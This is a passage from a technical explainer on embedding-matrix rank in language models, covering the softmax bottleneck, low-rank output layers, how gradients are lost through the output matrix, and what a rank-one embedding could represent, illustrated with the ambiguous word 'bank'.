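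A linear step alone has one learned vector for each of the 16 bits in these codes and adds up the vectors for the bits that are 1, so tokens with a bit in common always share part of the result. With a nonlinear step, the model can treat each token separately.

A neuron can detect the code for "bank" if it has a weight of +1 for each bit that is 1 in that code, a weight of −1 for each bit that is 0, and an offset of 1 minus the number of 1s. The weighted sum plus the offset is then 1 for "bank" and 1 lower for each bit that differs in another token's code. After a ReLU, the neuron outputs 1 for "bank" and 0 for every other token, so its output weights can add any vector to the hidden state for "bank" alone.

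A single layer with one such neuron per token could reproduce any learned embedding table. Real layers have far fewer neurons than the vocabulary has tokens, and they normalise their inputs, so a trained model must use a scheme that needs fewer neurons. The construction shows only that the codes don't prevent the model from giving each token its own representation.

An input embedding of rank 16 doesn't limit the hidden states to rank 16. For example, the two-bit codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) span two dimensions. Adding the output of a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) as a third coordinate gives (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which span three. Attention raises the rank further because it makes the hidden state for a token depend on the tokens before it.

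*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) replaces the input embedding table with a fixed code for each token, computed from its bytes and their positions, followed by one learned linear map. In GPT-2-sized models, validation loss was 2.5% lower than with an ordinary table. The improvement may not come entirely from the input embedding, because the ordinary model used weight tying while the new one had a separate output matrix. Words with similar spellings, such as "nation" and "notion", start out with similar codes, and Shravan expects the first attention layers to do more to tell them apart.

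### Both senses of "bank" enter as the same code

Like a learned embedding row, Bochkov's code for "bank" (or series of codes, if the tokenizer splits the word) is the same whether the text is about rivers or money. The bits record only the word's place in a list, so the input vector contains neither sense and has no overlapping sense directions to remove. The word is still just as ambiguous, and later layers have to determine its sense from the context.

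This is strong evidence against the idea that polysemy comes from an overcrowded input table. Bochkov did not test how well the models handle ambiguous words, so fixed codes might still make it somewhat easier or harder for later layers to separate their senses.

A learned table of low rank doesn't separate the senses either. The best rank-r approximation of a trained table multiplies every row by the same projection matrix P. If the row for "bank" is the weighted sum from the earlier example, the projection gives

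$$P\,v_{\text{bank}} \approx \tfrac34\,P\,v_{\text{money}} + \tfrac14\,P\,v_{\text{river}}$$

Projecting the embedding table to a lower rank keeps the weights of the two senses the same and never increases the distance between their vectors. A table trained at low rank from the start could have different weights, but it would still have one row for both senses.

### What learned rows contribute

Models can work with meaningless codes as input. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) went further and claimed that learned embeddings get in the way, based on models whose input was pictures of characters, kept fixed during training. One such model scored 22.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while the same model with a learned table scored 11.4%. Bochkov attributed the difference to "representational interference", a conflict between learning a token's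 form and learning its meaning in the same vector.

The scores don't support this explanation. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so neither model showed any knowledge of the subjects, and a score as low as 11% suggests a problem with how the model answered. In the May 2026 experiment, the models with the learned table and those with fixed codes all scored about 24% on the same test without worked examples. Among the larger models, where a difference is easier to detect, those with the learned table scored higher on most of the informative benchmarks.

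Learned rows also show direct evidence of meaning. Shravan examined six models with up to 671 billion parameters and found that the nearest neighbours of "run" were mostly variants such as "Run" or "run" with a space in front. Shravan sees this as clustering by typography rather than meaning, but a model receives these variants as unrelated ID numbers, without their letters, so it must have learned from their use that they belong together.

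Models also use this information. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the row for "winter" towards "beautiful", the models' answers about the word changed. They point out that an embedding matrix consists of weights, so the relations in it affect every text the model processes. A model with fixed codes has to build such relations in its layers instead.

How much meaning a row acquires depends on how often its token occurs. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the rows of the most frequent words lose all trace of their random starting values during training, while the rows of rarer words keep some trace. A rare token's learned row may therefore still be partly arbitrary. Over the last 85% of training, the rows that changed most belonged to rare, often technical words, and they moved closer to the rows of those words' inflected forms.

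## Limiting the rank of the output layer

A model can make up for a low-rank input embedding because many nonlinear layers follow it. Only the softmax follows the output matrix, so limiting that matrix's rank directly limits the predictions the model can make.

### The softmax bottleneck

Suppose a model makes predictions for N different contexts, where a context is the text up to the point of prediction. Stacking its final hidden states as the rows of an N by d matrix H gives all the logits at once:

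$$Z = H W^\top$$

The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so Z has rank at most d, even with millions of contexts and 50,257 tokens. The softmax then subtracts one number from each row to turn the logits into log-probabilities:

$$\log p_{c,i} = z_{c,i} - \log\sum_j e^{z_{c,j}}$$

All entries in a row of the subtracted part are the same, so that part has rank one and the log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1. If the true log-probabilities of a language have a higher rank than that, no model of width d can match all of them, however powerful its layers are. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) derived this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* and named it the softmax bottleneck. If W has a rank r lower than d, the log-probabilities have rank at most r + 1.

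Another way to see the limit is as a set of equations that the model's probabilities always satisfy. For any r + 2 tokens there are weights aᵢ, not all zero, with

$$\sum_i a_i w_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i a_i = 0$$

because these are only r + 1 conditions on r + 2 unknowns. The weighted sum of the logits is then zero for every hidden state, and the number that the softmax subtracts cancels. This leaves Σ aᵢ log pᵢ = 0 in every context. At GPT-2's full rank of 768, it can take 770 tokens to form such an equation, which usually restricts each of them very little. At rank 2, every group of four tokens has one.

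Take an invented output matrix of rank 2 with the rows king = (1, 1), queen = (−1, 1), man = (1, −1) and woman = (−1, −1). The first coordinate separates male from female and the second royal from common. Since king + woman = queen + man, the model's probabilities satisfy

$$p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman}) = p(\text{queen})\,p(\text{man})$$

in every context. The table gives three sets of next-word probabilities that a text might call for.

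| Context | king | queen | man | woman | Can the model match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The coronation of the" | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| "The beard of the" | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | Yes |
| "The king met a woman. One of them left, namely the" | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | No |

In the last row, the left side of the equation would be 0.24 and the right side 0.0001. The model gets the lowest average loss in that row by giving each of the four words a probability of 25%. A third coordinate, +1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "queen" and "man", would solve the problem. It doesn't correspond to any recognisable property of people, but the model needs it to give only "king" and "woman" a high probability.

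### Next words with other words between them

Chang and McCallum (2022) report a similar problem with GPT-2 in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. The model's output rows for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" roughly form a parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners. A hidden state that favours both has to point towards the middle, which is also midway between "queen" and "man".

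Chang and McCallum prove that linearly dependent rows cause such conflicts at any width, so a wider hidden state doesn't help if the four rows stay in one plane. In practice the rows are only approximately dependent, so the right ranking is possible, but it can require a hidden state with a very large norm, which may distort the probabilities of other words.

They tested this with sentences that mention two words and stop just before one of them has to follow. In one, a speaker who has visited Paris and Germany is about to name the favourite of the two. Here "Paris" and "Germany" are opposite corners, and "France" and "Berlin" are the other two. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on many such sentences, kept its output rows fixed, and tested it on word pairs not in the training set. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 89%, "France" 4.5% and "Germany" only 3.3%.

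Yang and colleagues invented the mixture of softmaxes, which avoids the conflict. The model computes several vectors from its final hidden state, applies the softmax to each, and averages the resulting probabilities. One vector can then raise the probability of "Paris" and another that of "Germany". Averaging after the softmax removes the rank limit because the logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the vectors. Averaging the vectors before the softmax would keep the limit.

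Chang and McCallum's extended version of this method gave "Paris" 54%, "Germany" 39% and "France" 6%. A plain mixture of three softmaxes lowered perplexity from 2.30 to 1.75 for opposite corners in general. The improvement was smaller, from 2.11 to 1.87, for neighbouring corners such as "king" and "queen", which a single softmax can favour together.

The effect on ordinary web text was slight. The mixture of three lowered GPT-2 small's perplexity from 18.72 to 18.63, and the extended version lowered it to 18.29. The extended version's gains could be three to five times larger in the 5% to 10% most ambiguous contexts than in the rest. The conflict therefore exists at a rank of 768 but seldom makes predictions much worse.

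A much lower rank would cause more conflicts. By Radon's theorem, any r + 2 points in r dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the regions they enclose) overlap. No hidden state can then score every token in one group above every token in the other. At rank 16, every set of 18 tokens can be split this way.

The same problem arises when an ambiguous word allows different continuations. After "they walked down to the bank and", the next word could be "deposited" or "fished". A model with too low an output rank might be unable to give both words a high probability without doing the same for unrelated words whose embeddings lie between theirs. The constraint would make it harder for the model to express that both senses of "bank" are still possible, and wouldn't help it choose the right one.

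### How high a rank real text needs

Yang and colleagues hypothesised that the log-probabilities of natural language have a very high rank, because the likely next words depend on context in many subtle ways. If the rank were only a few hundred, they argued, every meaning would have to be a combination of a few hundred basic patterns, and linguists know of no such set. Their experimental evidence was indirect. In recurrent networks, the standard language models before transformers, a mixture of softmaxes lowered perplexity on a newspaper corpus from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* questioned whether a higher rank goes with better predictions, and Chang and McCallum accept that the rank limit alone doesn't explain why mixtures help.

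Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the hypothesis more directly. For about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models, Izzo counted which tokens followed each string in the whole corpus. Izzo then fitted a low-rank product of two matrices to these distributions, with one matrix supplying a freely chosen hidden state for each string and the other acting as the output matrix. At rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the fit was far closer to the real distributions than the predictions of any Pythia model, including the largest. The models' failure to match the data on this sample was therefore not due to the rank limit.

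A real model has to predict from far more than 84,000 contexts with the same output matrix, and Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank structure persists in larger samples. The test used only one rank, so it doesn't show what happens at ranks like 32.

The most likely tokens may need even fewer dimensions. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. If most of the probability in a typical context falls on a few tokens, errors in the probabilities of the remaining thousands may matter little.

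A standard construction with polynomials shows how few dimensions can be enough in principle. To let a model give any k tokens any probabilities, assign each token i a different number tᵢ and the row

$$w_i = (t_i,\ t_i^2,\ \dots,\ t_i^{2k})$$

The token's logit is then a polynomial in tᵢ whose coefficients are the entries of the hidden state. The polynomial needs no constant term, because the softmax would cancel it. The polynomial −(t − t₁)²(t − t₂)²…(t − t_k)² is zero at the k chosen tokens and negative at all others. Multiplying it by a large number makes the other tokens arbitrarily unlikely, and adding a polynomial of lower degree sets the probabilities of the chosen ones. For two tokens the polynomial has degree four, so four dimensions are enough to give "king" and "woman", or any other two words, nearly all the probability.

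A low rank doesn't prevent good predictions in theory, but no practical model could use these output rows to make them. If 50,257 tokens were spread evenly between −1 and 1, neighbours would be 0.00004 apart, too close for the 16-bit numbers in common use to distinguish most of them. The hidden state would also need entries with values in the billions.

### Eight models that differ in output rank

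Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured how much a low output rank harms a model trained with it from the start. They trained eight models with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and identical bodies, each a six-layer transformer of width 4,096 based on Llama 3. They factorised the output matrix as ALBERT factorises its input table, and doubled its maximum rank r from one model to the next, from 32 to 4,096. Each model trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text.

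The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after about 700 million tokens, so by this measure it learned about 16 times faster. The table gives the final average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests and the perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

| Output rank r | Average accuracy (%) | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 | 407 |
| 64 | 45.2 | 130 |
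| 128 | 46.3 | 73 |
| 256 | 49.1 | 48 |
| 512 | 49.2 | 43 |
| 1,024 | 50.4 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 | 37.3 |

Performance suffers mainly at the lowest ranks. Above rank 1,024 the scores hardly change, and after 5 billion tokens the rank-2,048 model had slightly higher average accuracy than the rank-4,096 model. With only one model at each rank, gaps of a few tenths of a point could be chance, although the validation losses stayed in order of rank throughout training. The total parameter count varied only from 1.8 to 2.0 billion, too little to explain the large gaps at the lowest ranks.

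Limiting ALBERT's input embedding to rank 64 lowered performance by at most one point. In Godey and Artzi's models, limiting the output layer to rank 64 lowered performance by 5.6 points compared with full rank. The models and tests differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a low rank seems to reduce performance much more in the output layer than in the input embedding.

### Training signal lost at the output

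Since even a rank of 2 would in theory let a model give the likeliest next token its correct probability, Godey and Artzi looked for a cause in the training process. When the correct next token is y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and e_y is the one-hot vector for y. This gradient has one number per token. The layers below the output matrix receive only

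$$g_h = W^\top (p - e_y)$$

which has d numbers and varies in at most r dimensions. Any part of the logit gradient that is perpendicular to all the columns of W contributes nothing to this product, so it never reaches the layers.

Godey and Artzi found that the lost part has 95% to 99% of the full gradient's length in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the square of the full length. The surviving part therefore has about 14% to 31% of the full length, not 1% to 5%. This fits the cosines of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that they measured between the full and the surviving gradient.

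Losing a large part of the logit gradient is unavoidable when V is much larger than d. A random output matrix would preserve on average d/V of the gradient's squared length, which for GPT-2 small is 1.5%, or 12% of the length. A better matrix could preserve more for a given batch of text, since fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70% of the logit gradient in Pythia-1B, but training doesn't optimize the output matrix for this purpose.

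One example concerns an ambiguous word. In the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907", the full gradient at "May" mainly tells GPT-2 to raise that one token. After passing through the output matrix, the signal also raises other months, "Maya" and "Mayhem", and the verbs "Might", "Must" and "Shall". A small step of the hidden state along the signal changes the logit of token j by an amount proportional to

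$$w_j^\top W^\top(e_y - p)$$

so tokens whose rows overlap with the row for "May" rise along with it. GPT-2's row for "May" evidently overlaps with those of both months and modal verbs, although only the month fits this sentence. Lowering the rank would increase the overlaps between rows on average, by Welch's bound, so it would probably mix the senses in the training signal more.

However, the lost part may not be useful to the layers, because it describes changes to the logits that no change in the hidden state could produce with the current output matrix. The vector W⊤(p − e_y) is the exact gradient with respect to the hidden state. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, points out that the lost part still trains the output matrix.

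### A language with one repeated symbol

Godey and Artzi invented a language called SpamLang to separate what a model can express from what it can learn. Each text is one randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end, so predicting the next token only requires copying the previous one. A transformer can represent this rule almost perfectly for any vocabulary size, even with very few dimensions. Godey and Artzi trained transformers of width 576 on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, with vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols.

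The models learned the rule easily with small vocabularies and less reliably as the vocabulary grew. At the largest sizes, no tested learning rate led to proper convergence, and the trained models repeated a symbol for a few steps and then drifted to others. This rules out a lack of expressive power as the explanation for this failure.

Some of the difficulty may come from having fewer training examples of each symbol, rather than from gradient loss. The amount of text was fixed, so each symbol occurred about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times with the largest. The model also had to learn 128 times as many input and output rows with the largest vocabulary.

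In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026), Godey and Artzi tested their explanation by adding a second output layer that can copy a token from an earlier position in the text. This gives the training signal another path into the model. With a vocabulary of about 512,000 symbols, an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy on SpamLang, while the model with the copying layer solved the task. This result only weakly supports their explanation, because a model that can copy the previous symbol hardly needs to learn an output row for it.

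Two further experiments used ordinary text and models with 135 million parameters or fewer. In the first, the copying layer lowered the loss by 0.031, but by only 0.008 when Godey and Artzi blocked its gradient from reaching the layers below. Most of the benefit therefore came from the extra training signal to those layers. In the second, the copying layer brought no improvement to models that read and predict single bytes, with a vocabulary of 257 and a width of 576. Because the vocabulary is smaller than the width, the output matrix places no rank limit on these models' predictions, so the result is consistent with both the gradient explanation and the rank explanation.

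### Expressive power and ease of training

The results on expressive power concern whether suitable output rows and hidden states exist, but training may not find them. Gradient descent tends to give words with similar uses overlapping rows, which is how the parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" arises. The overlap lets a model apply what it learns about one word to another, but it also leads to the conflicts that Chang and McCallum describe. A layout like the polynomial one would allow any pair of words to rank first, but training is unlikely to arrive at it because neighbouring tokens would be related only by their numbers.

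Izzo's fit and Basri and Jacobs's proof suggest that limited expressive power does little harm at widths of a few thousand. At rank 32, it probably contributes to the higher loss, along with the poorer training signal. Godey and Artzi's eight models can't separate the two effects, because lowering r restricts both the predictions and the returned gradient.

Murugan separated the two by lowering only the rank of the gradient sent back into the transformer, leaving the logits and the updates to the output matrix unchanged. In the larger of the models tested, halving that rank raised the loss by 0.059 (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.101). A lower-rank gradient can therefore hurt training even when the predictions keep their full rank. But this test makes the gradient worse than it is in a normal model, and Murugan concludes that the experiments don't establish that the ordinary output layer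 is a harmful bottleneck.

The rank limit applies to output layers that compute all the logits in one linear step, and other designs can avoid it. *MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) gives each token a short sequence of arbitrary code numbers, such as 12, 40, 56 for "cat", and the model predicts the numbers one after another, with a small nonlinear network between steps. At about one billion parameters, this model predicted the last word of LAMBADA passages correctly 35.8% of the time, compared with 30.4% for a standard model with the same number of parameters. *MultiHashFormer* also changes the input embedding in the same way, so the output layer may not account for all of the improvement. Like Bochkov's binary codes at the input, these codes work because nonlinear steps can give each combination of numbers its own meaning.

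## What a rank-one embedding matrix can represent

No published study seems to have trained a language model with a rank-one embedding matrix at either the input or the output. Bochkov went as low as rank 16 at the input, and Godey and Artzi went as low as rank 32 at the output. But we can work out much of what a rank-one matrix could and couldn't do with algebra.

A rank-one matrix has the form

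$$E = a\,u^\top$$

where u is the shared vector and a lists one multiplier per token. Row i is aᵢu, a point on one line through the origin. The cosine between two tokens is 1 if their numbers have the same sign and −1 if they don't. (Welch's bound is exactly 1 in one dimension, so no other arrangement does better.) Cosines can then no longer express degrees of similarity. "River" is either exactly as similar to "money" as "loan" is, or its exact opposite.

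### Projection keeps the mixture

Projecting a trained table to a lower rank doesn't change the weights of a word's senses. At rank one, the projection matrix is P = uu⊤, with u of length one, and the sum of senses collapses to a single multiple of u:

$$P\sum_k \alpha_k v_k \;=\; \Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\,(u\cdot v_k)\Big)\,u$$

The projection P removes a sense only if the sense's vector is perpendicular to u. Because P is the same for all words, it then removes that direction from every word that uses it, so it can't remove the river sense from "bank" and leave it in "river".

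Each sense contributes αₖ(u·vₖ) to the one number that remains. Suppose "bank" is three quarters money and one quarter river, as in the earlier example, but u·vₖ is 0.01 for the money sense and 0.05 for the river sense. The money sense then contributes 0.0075 and the river sense 0.0125, so the rarer sense dominates. If the two products had opposite signs, the senses would partly cancel. Which sense dominates therefore depends on the strongest direction in the whole table as well as on how people use the word.

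An invented table of five words shows the effect. The first column measures how strongly each word is tied to texts about finance, and the second measures how strongly it is tied to texts about water. The best rank-one fit lies along u = (0.97, 0.26) and keeps about 64% of the squared weight.

| Word | Original row | Number on the line | Row after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| money, loan | (4, 0) | 3.87 | (3.74, 0.99) |
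| bank | (2, 2) | 2.45 | (2.36, 0.63) |
| river, shore | (0, 3) | 0.77 | (0.74, 0.20) |

"River" had no connection with finance before the fit. After the fit, its row, like every other row in the table, has almost four times as much finance as water, so it looks like a weak finance word.

"Bank" has lost more than two thirds of its water coordinate, but its new row is still half of the new row for "money" plus two thirds of the new row for "river", the same mixture as before. The lost water coordinate therefore isn't evidence of progress towards a single meaning. The new row for "bank" also equals 0.63 times the one for "money", or 3.2 times the one for "river", so nobody could work out the original mixture from it.

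The fit also changes the nearest neighbour of "bank". Before the fit, "bank" is closer to "river" (distance 2.2) than to "money" (2.8). Afterwards, it is closer to "money" (1.4) than to "river" (1.7). This happens only because the finance words have longer rows, so the fitted line lies closer to them. If "river" and "shore" had rows of length 4 and the finance words had rows of length 3, the same procedure would put "bank" closer to "river".

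Setting the second column to zero removes the water sense completely and keeps 62% of the squared weight, nearly as much as the best fit. "Bank" becomes (2, 0), a pure finance word, but "river" and "shore" become (0, 0), the same as a word unrelated to finance or water.

The number of meanings in a row and the rank of the table are separate properties, so giving each word one meaning doesn't require a low rank. If only the row for "bank" is changed, to (2, 0), each word in the table belongs to only one subject. The rank is still two because the finance words and the water words point along different lines, and any table whose words do so has a rank of at least two.

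A rank-one fit has to pass through the origin, which may make the example seem unfair. Subtracting the average row, (2, 1.6), removes this constraint, and a line fitted to the result keeps 99.5% of the remaining variation. The finance words are then at 2.6, the water words at −2.4 and "bank" at −0.2. This separates the two subjects well, although the table now has rank two because it needs both the average row and the line. But "bank" is between the subjects, and a word unrelated to either would be nearby, at −0.6.

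### What the first layer receives

A model trained with a rank-one input table from the start could choose the numbers aᵢ freely, so the projection argument doesn't apply to it. As long as no two tokens have the same number, each row still identifies its token in exact arithmetic. The difficulty is that transformers rescale their vectors before using them. Most current models use root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation before each attention and feed-forward step:

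$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here g is a list of learned scaling factors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If x = aᵢu and ε is negligible, the size of aᵢ cancels and only its sign remains:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(a_i u) \approx \mathrm{sign}(a_i)\; g \odot \frac{u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)}$$

The first attention step would therefore receive one of two vectors for any token in the vocabulary. A sentence of 20 tokens would reach it as a sequence of 20 vectors that differ only in sign. LayerNorm, the older method used in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, but it cancels the size of aᵢ in the same way.

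Normalisation changes only the copy that each step reads, so the residual stream keeps aᵢu at its full length. The attention step adds some output o, and the next normalisation acts on aᵢu + o. If o points in a different direction from u, the direction of the sum depends on aᵢ, so the feed-forward network can receive a different vector for each token. This works best when aᵢu and o have similar lengths. If aᵢu is much longer, the direction depends on little more than the sign of aᵢ, and if it is much shorter, aᵢ hardly affects the direction.

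In GPT-2 the same thing would happen one step earlier, because the model adds a position vector to each row before the first layer. Llama and Qwen models encode position inside the attention step instead. Even with a position vector, the tokens would be hard to tell apart. If the position vector is perpendicular to u, the sum of a row and that vector can point only in directions within a half circle, so the tokens would be as crowded as in a two-dimensional table.

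The constant ε preserves some information about the size of aᵢ, but only when aᵢ is very small. If ε is 0.00001, a common value, and u has an RMS of 1, a token with aᵢ = 0.001 has an RMS of 0.30 after normalisation (before the scaling by g). The RMS is 0.95 for a token with aᵢ = 0.01 and almost exactly 1 for every token with aᵢ above 0.1.

Some models deliberately use this arrangement for numbers instead of words. *xVal* (2023), a method for scientific data, represents each number in a text as its value times one learned vector. The default version is mainly sensitive to values around 1, but one can add more vectors that are sensitive to values around 10 or 0.1. *NuTime* (2023), a method for pretraining on time series, multiplies a measurement by a vector, adds a bias vector and applies LayerNorm. The bias corresponds to o in the sum above, so its size determines which measurements the result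 can distinguish. *NuTime* therefore combines several embeddings with biases of different sizes.

A line suits numbers because a model should usually treat 3.1 and 3.2 similarly, and *xVal* credits this continuity for better predictions at values absent from the training data. Words have no such order, so the tokens next to "bank" on the line would start with nearly the same embedding even if their meanings were unrelated, and the layers would need very abrupt functions to distinguish them.

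With Bochkov's 16-bit codes, one neuron with weights of 1 and −1 can pick out a single token. A neuron whose only input is a token's position on a line can only divide the vocabulary at a threshold, so it takes at least three neurons to pick out a token in the middle. If 50,257 tokens were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the neurons would need weights of about 25,000 to respond fully to one token and not at all to the next.

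Rounding would also be a problem. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many models use, only 4,096 values have an absolute value between 1/256 and 256, so most tokens would share their number with others unless the numbers ranged over dozens of orders of magnitude.

### Which tokens can rank first

At the output, a rank-one matrix reduces the hidden state h to one number, s = u·h. The logit of token i is aᵢs, and its probability is proportional to exp(aᵢs). The token with the largest aᵢ ranks first when s is positive, and the token with the smallest aᵢ ranks first when s is negative, so no other token can rank first in any context.

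A rank-one embedding matrix is an extreme case of a more general limit. David Demeter, Gregory Kimmel and Doug Downey showed in 2020 that a token can never rank first if its output row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows. With rank one, all the rows lie on a line and the hull is the segment between the two outermost tokens, so 50,255 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would be inside it.

The best use of such a layer may be to predict how common each token is. If aᵢ is the logarithm of the token's frequency fᵢ, then

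$$p_i \propto f_i^{\,s}$$

At s = 1 these probabilities equal the token frequencies, and other values of s only make the distribution sharper or flatter. The most common token in the language would rank first for every positive s, whatever the text was about.

Adding a learned bias to each logit makes a rank-one layer much more flexible. GPT-2's output layer has no biases, but those of some other models do. The logit becomes

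$$z_i = a_i s + b_i$$

which is a straight line when plotted against s. The token with the highest line at the current value of s ranks first. If bᵢ = −aᵢ²/2, then

$$z_i = \tfrac12 s^2 - \tfrac12 (s-a_i)^2$$

The softmax cancels the first term, so the token whose number is closest to s ranks first. Every token can now rank first in some context.

However, the runner-up to a token is always one of its neighbours on the line. After "they walked down to the bank and", the model could favour both "deposited" and "fished" only if they were neighbours, in which case they would also be close competitors in every other context.

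Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, give the number of different rankings that an output layer can produce. In one dimension with biases, this number is easy to derive. Two lines cross at most once, and each crossing swaps two tokens in the ranking, so V tokens have at most 1 + V(V − 1)/2 rankings. These are the counts for ten tokens:

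| Dimensions | Rankings without biases | Rankings with biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 46 |
| 2 | 90 | 916 |
| 3 | 1,742 | 10,366 |
| 5 | 128,288 | 342,964 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 (all) | 3,628,800 (all) |

The values in the rows and biases determine which rankings are possible but hardly affect how many, so training can change which distinctions a narrow layer keeps but can't increase their number.

Grivas and colleagues also point out that the range of the hidden state matters when there are biases, because some tokens rank first only within a limited region. They assumed that each entry of the hidden state stays between −100 and 100, and confirmed this for two translation models on 10 million sentence pairs. If s had the same range, 50,257 tokens would share an interval of length 200, an average of 0.004 each. In bfloat16, the values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so most tokens with intervals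 in that range could never rank first.

With a second dimension, any token can be the most probable, even without biases. Godey and Artzi prove this by placing the V output rows at different points on a unit circle. To predict a token, the hidden state points in the direction of that token's row and has length α. The token's logit is then α, and the logit of a token at an angle θ from it is α cos θ, which is smaller. As α increases from zero, the chosen token's probability rises continuously from 1/V towards 1, taking every value in between. No point on the circle is inside the convex hull of the others, so this works for a vocabulary of any size.

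This construction is as impractical as the polynomial one. With 50,257 evenly spaced tokens, neighbouring rows have a cosine similarity of 0.999999992, and giving one token a probability of 99% would require a hidden state of length nearly 700 million. As on the line, the next most likely tokens are always the top token's neighbours.

Tokens that can never rank first are rare in models of ordinary width. Grivas and colleagues found none in the seven language models they tested, which included BERT and GPT-2. They found some in 13 of 143 translation models, but these tokens were mostly rare fragments such as single characters. In simulations with 10,000 tokens and random embedding rows, they expected none above about 30 dimensions.

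Letting every token rank first doesn't ensure that a model performs well, though. Godey and Artzi's model with an output rank of 32 did much worse than the others, although a random layer of that width would probably have let every token rank first. In a rank-one model without biases, almost no token could rank first.

### The first direction that a word2vec model learns

Static word vectors give the best available evidence of what a rank-one table would contain after training. In *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form*, Kenyon-Dean (2019) derives that word2vec and GloVe both train the inner products of their vectors to approximate a slight variant of pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI is the log of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would do so by chance. In a one-dimensional model with a single table,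 each word i has one number aᵢ, and the inner product for words i and j is aᵢaⱼ, which is positive exactly when the two numbers have the same sign.

This causes a problem for ambiguous words. "Bank" occurs with both "money" and "river" more often than chance, so it needs the same sign as each of them. But then "money" and "river" also have the same sign, and the model has to predict that they occur together more often than chance. If they occur together less often than chance in real text, at least one of the three predictions is wrong. A one-dimensional model could represent two groups of words that never occur together, but it can't represent a word that belongs to both.

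Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which direction such a model learns first. They replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate for small weights, and weighted the word pairs so that frequent words don't dominate. Training then amounts to matching the inner products of the word vectors to the matrix

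$$M_{ij} = \frac{P(i,j) - P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac12\big(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)\big)}$$

where P(i) is the probability of word i and P(i, j) is the probability that i and j occur together. The entries have the same signs as the PMI. The best d-dimensional table consists of the d strongest eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. For d = 1, each word's number is simply its entry in the first eigenvector, times √λ₁.

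A wider model learns these directions one after another if its weights start out very small. The strength of direction k follows an S-shaped curve, which rises at about the time

$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k(0)^2}$$

where λₖ is the eigenvalue and sₖ(0) is the direction's starting strength. A direction with half the eigenvalue takes nearly twice as long to appear. Each new direction raises the effective rank by a step, so early in training the model passes through a stage in which one direction dominates.

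Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on two billion words of Wikipedia. In ordinary word2vec, the words closest to the strongest direction were "jones", "scott", "gary" and "frank", and the researchers interpret this direction as biography. The second direction was about government, the third was about geography, and one around the eleventh was about warfare. By the hundredth, there was no recognisable topic. The simplified model learned nearly the same directions and solved 65.1% of a standard set of word analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec.

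A one-dimensional table trained on Wikipedia in this way would therefore place all words on a scale of how biographical they are. That scale has a fairly clear meaning, but the entire vocabulary shares it. The number for "bank" would reflect how often the word occurs near people's names, and would not distinguish the financial sense from the river sense.

Karkada and colleagues also found that a smaller table contains a subset of the same directions as a larger one. For example, the first direction in a one-dimensional table is the same as the first in a 200-dimensional one. This is evidence against the idea that a low rank would make the remaining directions cleaner.

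Another of their results partly supports the low-rank idea. They compared pairs of words with the same relation, such as "went" and "going", and measured how consistent the difference between the two vectors was. A few of the strongest directions usually accounted for most of this difference, while many weaker ones added noise. With more dimensions, the relation became clearer at first and then less clear. Too high a rank can therefore blur a relation, but the relation was clearest with several directions, which rules out rank one. The extra noise didn't always lower accuracy on analogies, because a larger space also separates competing answers more.

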